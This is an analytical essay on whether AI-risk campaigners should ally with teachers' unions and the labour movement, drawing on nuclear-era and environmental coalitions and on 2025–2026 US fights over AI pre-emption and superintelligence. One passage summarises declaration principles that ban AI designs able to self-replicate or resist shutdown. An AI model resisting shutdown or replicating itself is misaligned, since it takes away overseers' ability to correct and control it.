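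In April 1983 Ward Wilson suggested a better approach in Education Week, advising teachers to point out the bias in their materials and invite a speaker who disagreed. Los Angeles did something similar when it trained about 150 teachers. The Los Angeles Times' *Teachers Prepare to Bring Nuclear Issues to Schools* reports that the speakers included Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and a member of Educators for Social Responsibility. Toronto's school board also stressed "balance" and still faced opposition, as Peace Magazine's *Peace Education* recounts, but a board that has invited both sides can defend itself much more easily.

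*Choices* is a strong argument against asking a teachers' union for lessons on human extinction, which AI-risk campaigners may want to do because few other allies can offer access to classrooms. The AFT's staff could also cite the 1983 resolution against such a request. Asking the union to lobby for rules on frontier AI as an organisation of citizens would be consistent with that resolution.

### How doctors made nuclear war a medical question

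Doctors could speak about nuclear war at work without facing the same objection, because they addressed colleagues and the public, not a captive audience of children. A group of Boston doctors, including the cardiologist Bernard Lown, founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in 1961. The following year the *New England Journal of Medicine* published their study of what a thermonuclear attack would do to the city.

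The most persuasive part of the doctors' case was their estimate of how little care they could give after a nuclear attack. In *The Physician's Role in the Postattack Period* (1962), Victor Sidel, Jack Geiger and Lown estimated that an attack could leave about 1,700 injured people for every doctor still able to work. A doctor who worked 20 hours a day and gave each patient ten minutes would need two weeks to see everyone once. Many patients would have burns that took a whole hospital team to treat in peacetime, and most of the hospitals would be gone.

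The doctors argued from this that medicine had no useful treatment after a nuclear attack. They held that doctors have a duty to prevent any disease they cannot treat, so preventing nuclear war was part of their job. PSR faded after the test-ban treaty of 1963 and revived at the end of the 1970s under Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician. It then took the argument from city to city, telling each audience what one bomb would do to their own city.

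The medical argument for preventing nuclear war is strong, but it does not show which policy would prevent one. Supporters of deterrence also wanted to prevent nuclear war and thought a large arsenal did so. Whether they were right was not a medical question. The American Medical Association stayed within its expertise in 1981 by adopting a policy that medicine had no adequate response to a nuclear war. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) went further and supported the nuclear freeze.

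Around 1980 the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to set aside 50,000 beds for casualties from a large war overseas. The department said it was planning for a conventional war, but some doctors persuaded their hospitals to decline, arguing that the plan encouraged people to think a nuclear war would be survivable. The refusals did not reduce the number of missiles, but they gave hospital staff a practical way to act on their concern about nuclear war.

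In 1980 Lown and a Soviet cardiologist, Yevgeny Chazov, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Chazov treated the Soviet leadership, which gave him access that no American campaigner could have won through petitions. In 1982 American and Soviet doctors discussed the effects of nuclear war on Soviet national television. IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, and critics immediately pointed out that Chazov had signed a letter denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov in 1973. The organisation had kept to nuclear war and avoided the subject of Soviet human rights, which made co-operation possible but exposed it to this criticism.

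The best evidence that the doctors affected policy concerns nuclear testing. Lown had been pressing Soviet officials to stop tests unilaterally. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt in the summer of 1985, met Lown and Chazov that December and extended the halt several times. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista used Soviet sources to trace how scientists and doctors with foreign contacts brought such ideas to the leadership. He argues that outsiders had few ways into the centralised Soviet system, but a leader they convinced could act quickly. Outsiders had easy access in the United States but found it much harder to get results there.

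Gorbachev had other reasons to stop testing. The arms race burdened a weak economy, and a halt made the Soviet Union look peaceful while the Americans kept testing. He also came to office wanting better relations with the West. The doctors probably influenced the choice and timing of a measure that suited him anyway. The United States did not join the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987.

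The doctors' effect on American policy is harder to find. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to release money for testing the new MX missile. Reagan became more willing to negotiate, but his own dislike of nuclear weapons, pressure from European allies, the coming election and Gorbachev's arrival could each explain part of the change. The doctors helped to make the consequences of nuclear war widely known, but that is weak evidence that they helped bring about the 1987 treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

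### Unions, the freeze and defence jobs

Supporting the freeze was in the interests of members of the NEA and other public employees' unions, because military spending competed with schools and services for federal money. The International Association of Machinists had more to lose because its members built missiles and military aircraft, yet its president, William Winpisinger, was one of the freeze's most prominent supporters in the labour movement.

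Winpisinger had an economic argument. A study his union commissioned in 1979 claimed that the money spent on the military would employ more Machinists in civilian industry. Even if this was true for the union as a whole, it might be no comfort to a member at a missile plant. She would lose her job when the contract ended, and the civilian job might go to someone else, in another state, years later.

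Supporters of the freeze therefore proposed "conversion", planning in advance for defence factories to make civilian products. Bills in Congress would have required such plans and supported workers during the change, but none became law. Machinists went on building weapons, and without a conversion law, a union could endorse the freeze fairly safely only because the freeze was unlikely to happen soon.

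The leaders of the AFL-CIO were much less supportive. Its president, Lane Kirkland, had helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending. His objection was about the Soviet Union as much as jobs, so no conversion plan would have satisfied him. Campaigners who assume a union opposes them only to protect its members' jobs can waste a lot of effort on the wrong compromise.

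### The BlueGreen Alliance and Keystone XL

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the United Steelworkers founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 around a shared interest in jobs in cleaner industry. Wind turbines need a lot of steel, so a law encouraging wind power could cut emissions and provide work for Steelworkers, especially if it favoured American suppliers. Other unions joined, including the AFT and the Laborers' International Union of North America, which represents construction workers.

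The Keystone XL pipeline would have carried oil from Canada's tar sands towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. Environmental groups made it their main target because extracting this oil produces unusually high emissions. The Laborers and several other construction unions had agreed with the pipeline company that their members would build it. In 2011 the State Department expected construction to employ 5,000 to 6,000 people temporarily. A later estimate put the number of permanent jobs at about 50.

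Construction workers always move from one temporary job to the next, and in early 2012 many of them were unemployed after the housing crash. Opponents of the pipeline often pointed out that it would create only fifty permanent jobs, but this did not address the workers' need for work.

President Obama rejected the pipeline on 18 January 2012. Several unions in the alliance, including the Steelworkers, joined environmental groups in supporting his decision. The Laborers left the alliance two days later. Their president, Terry O'Sullivan, called the Sierra Club and another environmental group "job killers", but he was angriest with the unions that had sided with them.

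The alliance itself had taken no position on the pipeline, which probably helped it survive. Most of its other unions had few members who would have worked on the project, and they stayed in the alliance. The drawback for the environmental groups was that they had to fight the best-known climate battle of the time outside their own alliance. The Trump administration approved the pipeline, but the company abandoned it in 2021 after President Biden revoked its permit.

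### Why some labour coalitions held

Job losses explain the Laborers' exit well, but they are less useful for explaining why other unions stayed with environmental groups for decades. Brian Obach, who studied these relationships in several American states for *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004), found that co-operation was more common than the familiar story of jobs against the environment suggests, and that it depended partly on how broad an organisation's concerns were. A union that exists to win work for one trade will judge an environmental rule by its effect on that trade, whereas a union with members in many industries can more easily support a rule that hurts a few of them.

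Obach also found that organisations learn from working together. In New Jersey, unions wanted employers to tell workers which chemicals they handled, and residents wanted to know what nearby factories released. They campaigned together for a 1983 law that gave both groups the right to this information. Their leaders came to know and trust one another, which made later co-operation easier. Similarly, the Steelworkers published a report on the environment in 1990 that treated global warming as a serious threat, 16 years before the alliance began.

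The need to keep members' support limits the positions union leaders can take, though. On Obach's account, the Laborers' leaders were not being short-sighted, because a construction workers' union that stood by while its allies blocked construction work would have struggled to explain its purpose.

Fred Rose's *Coalitions Across the Class Divide* (2000) adds a cultural explanation. Rose studied disputes over logging in the Pacific Northwest and the peace movement's efforts to convert military industry to civilian production. Middle-class campaigners, he argues, tend to believe that people act once they understand a problem, so they educate and appeal to universal values. Working-class organisations more often start from members' immediate interests, expect leaders to bargain and judge allies by their loyalty. Campaigners therefore see unions as selfish, while union members think it is easy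 for campaigners to hold high principles when other people will lose their jobs.

Rose found that coalitions relied on "bridge builders", people who knew both sides and could explain each to the other. A former logger who had joined an environmental group could tell its members why a proposed retraining scheme insulted the people it was meant to help. This seems right, but a researcher is most likely to meet such people in successful coalitions, and some coalitions may have failed despite having them. Rose's class division also fits teachers imperfectly, since they are university-educated professionals in a labour union. AI-risk campaigners may find teachers easier to talk to than construction workers, but still misjudge how much a local union officer cares about a broken promise.

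The two books suggest different remedies. Obach's findings favour choosing unions with broad concerns and starting with a modest project. Rose's account favours first recruiting a teacher or union organiser who has a say in the campaign's decisions. A campaign could do both, but neither would have kept the Laborers in an alliance whose members opposed a pipeline the Laborers were about to build. Only a union with habits like those of the dockworkers Ahlquist and Levi studied might have accepted losing that work.

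### The AFT and fossil-fuel divestment

In July 2022 the AFT's convention adopted a resolution in favour of moving pension money out of fossil-fuel companies and into projects that benefit workers and communities. The resolution linked climate change, which was remote from contract negotiations, to members' retirement savings, a much closer concern. It also treated climate change as a financial risk, because fossil-fuel shares could lose much of their value if governments restricted emissions.

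The AFT could not carry out the demand itself, because it could not instruct a pension fund to sell. Boards of trustees run the public pension funds that cover most teachers, and the law requires them to act in the financial interest of the people whose pensions they manage. The union could lobby trustees and support candidates for the seats that members elect.

Progress on divestment was uneven afterwards, and little of it can be traced to the resolution. Trustees of New York City's teachers' fund had already voted to divest in January 2021. A California bill would have made the state's two largest public funds, including the teachers' fund, sell their shares in big fossil-fuel companies by 2031. The state senate passed it in 2023, but the funds opposed it and it died in the assembly the next year. Politicians on the other side used the same method. In March 2024 the fund that supports Texas's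 public schools withdrew $8.5 billion from the investment firm BlackRock, accusing it of boycotting oil companies.

Members risked less than they might have feared. Most public school teachers have a pension that pays a set amount regardless of how its investments perform, and employers and taxpayers cover much of any shortfall. When some New York City employees sued over divestment, a judge dismissed the case in 2024 because their pensions were not in danger. The low risk made the resolution easier to accept, so the vote does not prove that members would make sacrifices for the climate.

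Divestment also affects companies only indirectly. When a pension fund sells its oil shares, someone else buys them and the company can keep drilling. Funds that keep their shares can vote at company meetings, which may be more useful to AI-risk campaigners. Public pension funds own large stakes in Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and a union could ask trustees to vote for independent audits of AI models. These votes are usually advisory, and some AI developers have no publicly traded shares.

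### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Members' stake | The risk in the body's own terms | Internal opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEA and *Choices* | Little beyond public trust | Children's fears and civic education | Some dissent among delegates; strong attack from the rival AFT | Wide use in schools; no known effect on arms policy |
| PSR and IPPNW | Professional reputation | An untreatable disease that doctors must prevent | Disagreement over deterrence and over working with Soviet officials | Greater public awareness; probable influence on the Soviet test halt |
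| Machinists and the freeze | Jobs in weapons factories | Military spending as a net loss of jobs | Defence workers' fears; AFL-CIO leaders' anti-communism | Endorsement, but no conversion law |
| Laborers and the BlueGreen Alliance | Construction work on Keystone XL | Jobs in cleaner industry | Split between construction unions and others | Laborers left; alliance continued |
| AFT and divestment | Pension funds, with most members' benefits guaranteed | Financial risk to retirement savings | Resistance mainly from outside, including pension funds | Policy adopted; little change traceable to it |

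Nuclear campaigners could point to Hiroshima. PSR's doctors knew what the bomb did to bodies and could count the hospital beds in Boston. There is no comparable calculation for loss of human control over AI. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face show what today's systems can do, but not how a catastrophe would unfold.

Nuclear weapons also had no everyday use in schools, so a delegate who wanted the NEA to act on them had little to vote for except the freeze. AI is used in schools, and a union can choose from dozens of smaller demands about that use. Teachers therefore need no persuading that the technology matters to them, but a union can spend all its effort on chatbots and grading software and believe that it has dealt with AI.

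Teachers' jobs do not depend on training larger models, so in this respect the AFT and NEA are freer to act than the Machinists or the Laborers were. Unions whose members build data centres are in a position much closer to the Laborers', and the labour movement is already divided over data centres.

A halt to training advanced AI would also be harder to arrange and check than a halt to nuclear tests. Gorbachev could stop Soviet tests with an order, and seismographs in other countries could detect most cheating. An AI halt would require several private companies and at least two governments to stop training, and seismographs can't detect training runs.

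The earlier alliances also had many years to build trust. Lown met Gorbachev 23 years after the Boston study appeared, and the Steelworkers had been discussing global warming for 16 years before they helped to found the BlueGreen Alliance. Campaigners who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long, so they will have to depend much more on unions and professional bodies whose demands already overlap with theirs.

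## Choosing shared demands and weighing what an alliance costs

An alliance between a teachers' union and AI-risk campaigners can be as loose as a joint statement, which commits each partner to little beyond the text. Cooperating on one bill also requires lobbying, but the work ends with the vote. A lasting coalition, such as the BlueGreen Alliance, has staff, a budget and rules for taking positions, and its members expect one another to help on issues they would not have chosen themselves. The best-documented examples from 2025 and 2026 are joint statements and campaigns on particular bills.

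### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the think tank behind a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In January 2026 it brought unions, religious groups, conservatives and AI-risk campaigners together in New Orleans to ratify a text they had drafted over several workshops. Hardin (2026) announced the resulting 33 principles on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*.

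The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's technology institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but the AFL-CIO itself and the NEA did not. Other signatories include the AI-risk campaign groups PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Randi Weingarten signed as an individual, as did Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

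The declaration calls for the development of superintelligence to be "prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". FLI had organised a similar statement in October 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) quotes a slightly different condition from that statement, a consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably".

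The change from "will" to "can" makes the ban easier to lift. Scientists might agree that a careful company could build superintelligence safely but doubt that any company would. The ban would then stay in place under the October wording but could be lifted under the March wording. The drafters may not have intended the difference, and most signatories probably never compared the two texts.

Several other principles would also bind AI developers, calling for off-switches, independent oversight before a company develops highly autonomous systems, and a ban on designs that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. At least on paper, labour's demands were diluted more than the campaigners' were. The campaigners kept nearly everything they wanted, while the unions got principles on children, liability and a democratic say in how AI changes work, but nothing on collective bargaining or the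 surveillance of employees.

The strong wording of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) was easy to agree on because the declaration obliges nobody to act. In the version the Future of Life Institute issued, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added that the provisions on liability would need more work. The AI resolution the AFT's convention adopted four months later has no clause on superintelligence. A campaigner can truthfully say that the AFT signed the declaration, but it would be misleading to say the union's delegates voted for a ban.

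FLI also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that 69 per cent agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists consider it safe, and 9 per cent disagreed. The agree-or-disagree format and FLI's interest in the answer may have raised the first figure, but the wide margin suggests that a union could support the idea without embarrassment. The result does not show that voters care much about the issue, and existential risk came last in the Seismic poll.

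### The letter on workers

In the spring of 2026, AI advocacy groups returned the favour by backing the unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) is a joint letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. The AFL-CIO, the AFT and several other large unions signed it, as did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that also works on AI risk. FLI added its name after the organisers had sent the letter to Congress.

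The letter calls for a federal "floor, not a ceiling", meaning a minimum standard that states may exceed. It covers discrimination, privacy, surveillance and lost jobs, but does not mention model testing, outside audits of developers, loss of control or superintelligence. The AI-risk groups signed a text that contains no rule on frontier AI, though it would leave states free to pass their own.

Signing the letter may still have been sensible, because it committed the groups to nothing that conflicts with their aims, and a union officer is more likely to return a call from someone who has already helped. But there is no public sign that the unions promised anything in exchange. The AFT signed at least four joint texts on AI between June 2025 and May 2026, including a statement published by AI Now Institute against the Trump administration's AI plans. Because it signs such texts so often, it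 may not feel indebted to the groups for one more signature.

The letter also accuses the administration of doing the bidding of "tech oligarchs". FLI had just recruited Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to its declaration, and Republican staff who read both texts could reasonably wonder which side FLI was on. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that White House officials and prominent people in Silicon Valley had already called FLI's work "AI doomerism".

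### The fight against pre-emption

Unions and AI-risk campaigners have worked most effectively towards the same goal when opposing federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025 a Senate budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws. In a joint letter (AFL-CIO, 2025), unions including the AFT objected that the moratorium would block state action on worker surveillance, firing by algorithm and deepfakes. AI-risk campaigners wanted to keep states free to regulate developers. Neither group had to adopt the other's reasons, because both needed the same vote.

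Supporters of the moratorium offered to shorten it to five years. On 30 June the AFL-CIO's president wrote to senators that the compromise was "dangerously worse than the original version" and asked them to strike the whole provision (AFL-CIO, 2025). The Senate did so the next day by 99 votes to 1.

The margin was so large that it is hard to say whose opposition mattered. Public Citizen, a consumer group quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), credited Democrats, Republicans, social conservatives, parents' groups, medical professionals and child-safety groups, and did not mention unions. California, New York and Illinois all passed their frontier AI laws after the vote, and a ten-year ban would probably have blocked them.

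That November, Republican leaders tried to put pre-emption into the annual defence bill. The AFL-CIO's president warned that pre-emption would roll back protections already in force (Shuler, 2025). Congress left it out again, and in December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The choice became harder in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act that combined pre-emption of state laws with measures the campaigners wanted. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers of the most capable models would have had to disclose information, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and work with independent verifiers. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, according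 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Labour refused the exchange. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, Weingarten and the president of the flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" and called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a joint letter from advocacy groups, agreed that transparency from the largest developers was worth having, but called pre-emption the heart of the proposal and the rest "wrapping".

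Some AI-risk groups objected to the pre-emption clause but were more willing to bargain. The sponsors split up the draft and in July moved its frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption. In sponsors' material on Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the new bill "meaningfully better" than the draft. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that she also planned to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

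The unions' refusal and the campaigners' bargaining may have helped each other, since a sponsor whose proposal labour rejects outright has a reason to accept amendments from critics who might still support it. The sponsors had also heard from many other groups, and Democrats had won both houses of Congress by November, so the revisions are weak evidence that any one tactic worked.

The episode is better evidence about vetoes. Encode could negotiate because no agreement with the AFT prevented it. In a coalition that acted only when every member agreed, the unions' "hard no" in June could have kept Encode out of the talks that improved the bill. The same rule would also let the unions stop campaigners from accepting a weak deal on workers' rights in exchange for audits.

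| Joint effort | Form | Frontier rules in the text | Members' demands in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Joint statement | Bar on superintelligence, off-switches, oversight before development | Child protection and a democratic say over changes to work; no bargaining rights |
| Letter on workers, spring 2026 | Joint statement | None | Workers' rights, privacy and a federal minimum |
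| Opposition to the Senate moratorium, 2025 | Parallel work on one vote | None, but states stayed free to pass them | None, but states stayed free to pass workplace rules |
| Opposition to the Great American AI Act, 2026 | Parallel work on one bill | Audits, incident reports and disclosure survived in the FRONTIER Act | State protections for minors and rules for users of AI would stay |

### The case for an alliance

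The people who argue most openly for an alliance think AI-risk campaigners cannot win alone. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the law contains. He sees lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of one problem, a small group of unaccountable investors and executives. On this view, a union that fights employers' use of AI is already opposing the right people.

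John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, makes a more practical argument in the same essay. Extinction is his main concern, but he thinks campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". A parent who comes to a meeting about chatbots can stay to hear about loss of control. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, adds that the field rarely tries anything without proof that it works. Nobody has yet built a broad coalition on AI risk, so campaigners who wait for proof that one works will never build it.

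*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends going to unions, churches and town halls and making concentrated power the common ground. Audits follow fairly naturally from that idea because they take some decisions about safety away from the company. A tax on large AI companies, which the AFT already wants, follows from it too, but would not change the most dangerous models. A publicly owned developer, like a private one, could lose control of a model.

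Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, says an alliance needs a common goal, a condition that the other supporters tend to skip. She told Transformer that the climate movement can hold very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether the groups worried about AI could agree on such a goal, though regular meetings might help them find one. Opposition to pre-emption united them for a while, but that goal concerns who may make rules and leaves their content open.

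### The case against an alliance

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht starts from how little anyone knows about which safety policies will work. He argues that the right demands change as the technology does, so a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be defending an unworkable policy. Experts can drop a demand in a week, but members of a mass movement see such a change as betrayal.

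He adds that a movement needs visible victories, and that people can't see a reduction in extinction risk. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people died. He expects that without a similar measure, members will drift towards causes with clearer results, such as inequality or the environment. The same could happen inside a union, where delegates can see that a classroom has stopped using chatbots but not that a model has become easier to shut down.

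Leicht's third concern is credibility. He credits the 99–1 vote to popular opposition that senators believed was genuine, especially on the right. If safety funders had visibly organised that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it. Later events are some evidence against this concern. FLI launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in 2026, and the sponsors of the Great American AI Act still made concessions a few months later. But Leicht could reply that the sponsors were responding to experts who proposed amendments, which is the approach he favours.

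Leicht accepts some ties with labour. He recommends narrow organisations that speak for one group on one issue, and gives labour and artists' copyright as examples. A teachers' union that supports a single bill for its own reasons fits his advice quite well, but a permanent coalition with a long list of demands does not.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, doubts that AI safety campaigners and their partners would agree on enough facts to set shared priorities. He told Transformer that passionate people who understand AI poorly would overwhelm the safety campaigners, and he cited data centres' water use as a point of disagreement. A union could fairly answer that its members understand their workplaces better than the campaigners do.

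Another objection, common on the forum LessWrong, is to alliances that depend on an ambiguous word. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called them "conflationary alliances" in a 2023 post. He had asked roughly 30 people what they meant by "consciousness" and got many different answers, though people often assumed everyone else meant the same thing. They agreed that consciousness was valuable partly because they had never compared definitions.

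"Human control" could work the same way. A teacher may take it to mean that she, rather than a grading program, decides whether a pupil passes, while PauseAI takes it to mean that people can still stop a system smarter than they are. Both can sign a declaration that humanity must remain in control and discover their disagreement only when someone drafts a bill. A bill that covers only grading programs would give the union what it signed for without meeting PauseAI's demand.

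The declaration does not define superintelligence either. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, told reporters at its launch that superintelligence can by definition "replace every human job". That definition gives unions an obvious reason to care, but it could also lead them to settle for a law against replacing workers, which would not stop a company from building the system.

Ambiguity does less damage when partners agree on the exact wording of a demand. Two organisations that support "a yearly audit by a firm the developer does not own" can have different reasons for it and still know when they have won. The unions and campaigners who opposed the Senate moratorium agreed on even less, but this did not hurt them because senators had to vote on one specific provision.

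*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* warns against mixing the politics that AI safety cannot avoid, such as licensing and treaties, with "hobby politics" such as immigration or the Middle East. Each unrelated position makes the movement less credible to people who disagree with that position. A campaign that works with the AFT on one bill does not have to defend the union's resolutions on Iran or firearms, but a permanent partner would often face questions about them.

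### Distraction and party cues

Critics of AI-risk campaigners have long claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. A union that believes this has a reason to refuse an alliance with the campaigners. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, then measured their concerns.

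People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more in every case. The headlines were assigned at random, so differences in people's earlier opinions cannot easily explain the result. This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms.

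The experiments do not show whether an alliance would draw attention away from immediate harms. Reading a few headlines is very different from months of campaigning, and a person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one more easily than a legislature can take up another bill. A committee with time for one hearing on AI has to choose between grading software and model audits. AI-risk campaigners also fear the reverse, that immediate harms will push catastrophe off the agenda, and they have some reason to, given the finding that people already care far more about immediate harms.

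Evidence on partisan cues is less encouraging. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even the strict plan if told Democrats supported it, and conservative students backed even the generous one if told Republicans did. Most denied that the party label had influenced them.

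In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared decades of news coverage with opinion polls to study how this may have happened with climate change. They found that Republicans' scepticism followed statements by Democratic politicians. Many Republicans seem to have formed their views by noticing who was in favour. The study can't rule out every other cause, but it is a warning for any campaign whose best-known ally gives almost all its donations to Democrats.

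Neither study tested a teachers' union or an AI bill. A union's name may be a weaker cue than a party's. Voters who see both Bannon's and Weingarten's names on the declaration get opposing cues, so it carries less partisan risk than the letter on workers. A campaign that tests messages on Republican voters could include a joint endorsement by the AFT and a conservative group among them.

### Labour's division over data centres

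Data centres are the issue most likely to break an alliance between AI-risk campaigners and the labour movement as a whole. Training the largest models requires enormous data centres, so halting their construction would slow AI development, but it would also take work from the electricians, pipefitters and labourers who build them.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a moratorium on data-centre construction. Shapero's *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* reports that the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the car workers' union, the AFT and the NEA joined Sanders in 2026 at a press conference about AI and jobs. Their presence was not an endorsement of the moratorium. Axios found that unions at the AFL-CIO's convention in June saw opportunities for union members to build data centres, while also demanding rules on AI.

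Teachers' unions have less to lose, and both national unions already want some limits on data centres. But the AFT belongs to the AFL-CIO alongside the construction unions, and it may need their support on school funding or the right to bargain. Backing a moratorium at the request of AI-risk campaigners would use up some of its goodwill with other unions, as well as its lobbyists' time.

Obligations to allies can conflict with campaigners' own aims. Campaigners in a lasting coalition with construction unions might have to stay silent about a data centre that would train a more dangerous model, while those allied with environmental groups might have to oppose one that an AI company wanted for safety testing. Demands for outside audits and incident reports avoid this conflict, because a developer can meet them without stopping the construction that employs union members.

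Working only with the AFT, and only on duties for AI developers, would spare the construction unions from taking a side. It would also give up the wider labour movement's support, which was useful against pre-emption. The same coalition probably cannot both win over construction unions and stop construction, so a campaigner has to decide which bill comes first.

### A break-even calculation

Campaigners can estimate how much dilution to accept by comparing expected values. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they have a 5 per cent chance of passing their full demand alone and a 20 per cent chance of passing 40 per cent of it with a union. If the full demand is worth 1, the expected value is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 alone and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 with the union, so the alliance is better.

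The break-even share, *s*, is the share of the demand that must survive for the two options to be equally good. Here 0.20 × *s* = 0.05, so *s* = 0.25, and the alliance is worth joining if more than a quarter of the demand survives.

The alliance may also drive away supporters whom the campaign will need later, such as Republican legislators who distrust the union. If campaigners value that loss at 0.02, the alliance is worth 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, only slightly more than going alone, and the break-even share becomes (0.05 + 0.02) ÷ 0.20, or 35 per cent. If they value it at 0.03, the break-even share reaches 40 per cent and the alliance is worth no more than going alone.

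| Chance of success together | Break-even share | Break-even share with a loss of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 25% | 35% |
| 30% | 17% | 23% |

The answer depends heavily on the chance of joint success, which nobody knows to within ten percentage points, so honest estimates might support either choice. The calculation is still useful because it requires people who disagree about an alliance to say whether they disagree about the chance of winning, how much the alliance would dilute their demands, or how many supporters they would lose.

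It also assumes that a demand loses value in proportion to how much of it is cut. But an audit law may keep most of its wording and be worth almost nothing if auditors lose access to the model. A heavily cut law may still be valuable if the clause that mattered survives. Campaigners should therefore decide before negotiations which clauses they cannot give up.

Going alone does not protect a demand from dilution either. California's SB 1047 had few union backers beyond the actors' union, but its duties on model training still disappeared before SB 53 became law. If only 60 per cent of the demand would survive a campaign without allies, going alone is worth 0.03 and the break-even share falls to 15 per cent, before accounting for any lost supporters.

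The calculation omits what happens after a law passes. A weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass by creating an agency and a habit of reporting, or it can leave legislators thinking they have dealt with the problem. The calculation also leaves out laws that make matters worse, such as one that adds modest federal duties but abolishes better state ones, in which case the surviving share would be negative.

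The union has to make its own calculation, and the result may be different. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of passing a law on student-facing AI by itself, and adding frontier rules to the bill would lower that chance to 20 per cent. The union would lose by joining even if its whole demand stayed in the bill. It would need something else in return, such as the campaigners' help with another bill.

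### Three possible shared demands

Some teachers' unions support a pause on AI in classrooms from kindergarten to eighth grade, and New York City already has one for student-facing tools. The pause contains no rule on frontier AI, so it would meet none of the campaigners' own demand, and they could support it only as a favour to the unions. Doing so would carry fairly little political risk, because parents of both parties worry about screens and even Republican-led Oklahoma has limited AI in schools.

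Backing the pause could still hurt the campaign. It could alienate some technical supporters who think a good AI tutor would help children, and the evidence is mixed enough that they may be right. Legislators could also pass the pause and decide they have done enough on AI for the year. Before helping, campaigners should ask what the union will do in return and by when. They should look for a commitment they can check, such as signing their letter on audits before the committee votes, rather than a general promise of friendship.

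Outside audits that consult workers would suit both partners better. A bill could require an independent firm to audit each large developer every year and interview employees without their managers present, and it could protect employees who report a danger. Similarly, American workplace-safety law already lets an employees' representative accompany a government inspector. The frontier rule would stay intact, and the union would gain a precedent for giving workers a say in how companies govern AI.

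Audits also carry less partisan risk. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure and outside auditing. That support makes legislation more likely to pass, but it also means a union's help might add little. Unions could be more useful in making the audits strict, by insisting that auditors talk to engineers as well as the people the company puts forward.

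The main danger is that the bill's scope would grow. A union with no members at OpenAI may ask to extend the audits to every employer that uses AI on its staff. Business groups outside the AI industry would then oppose the bill, as they opposed California's first attempt to regulate firing by algorithm. The partners could also disagree about pre-emption, because the AFT might reject a strong federal audit requirement that overrode state laws while campaigners wanted to accept it. They should agree at the start that either may publicly leave the alliance without blocking the other.

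Many campaigners most want a ban on superintelligence, and the AFT has already endorsed one. The next step, lobbying for the Sanders–Casar bill and its pause on advanced AI development, would be much harder for the union. It would bring the AFT into conflict with AI companies, and perhaps with construction unions, over a danger that its 2026 resolution does not mention.

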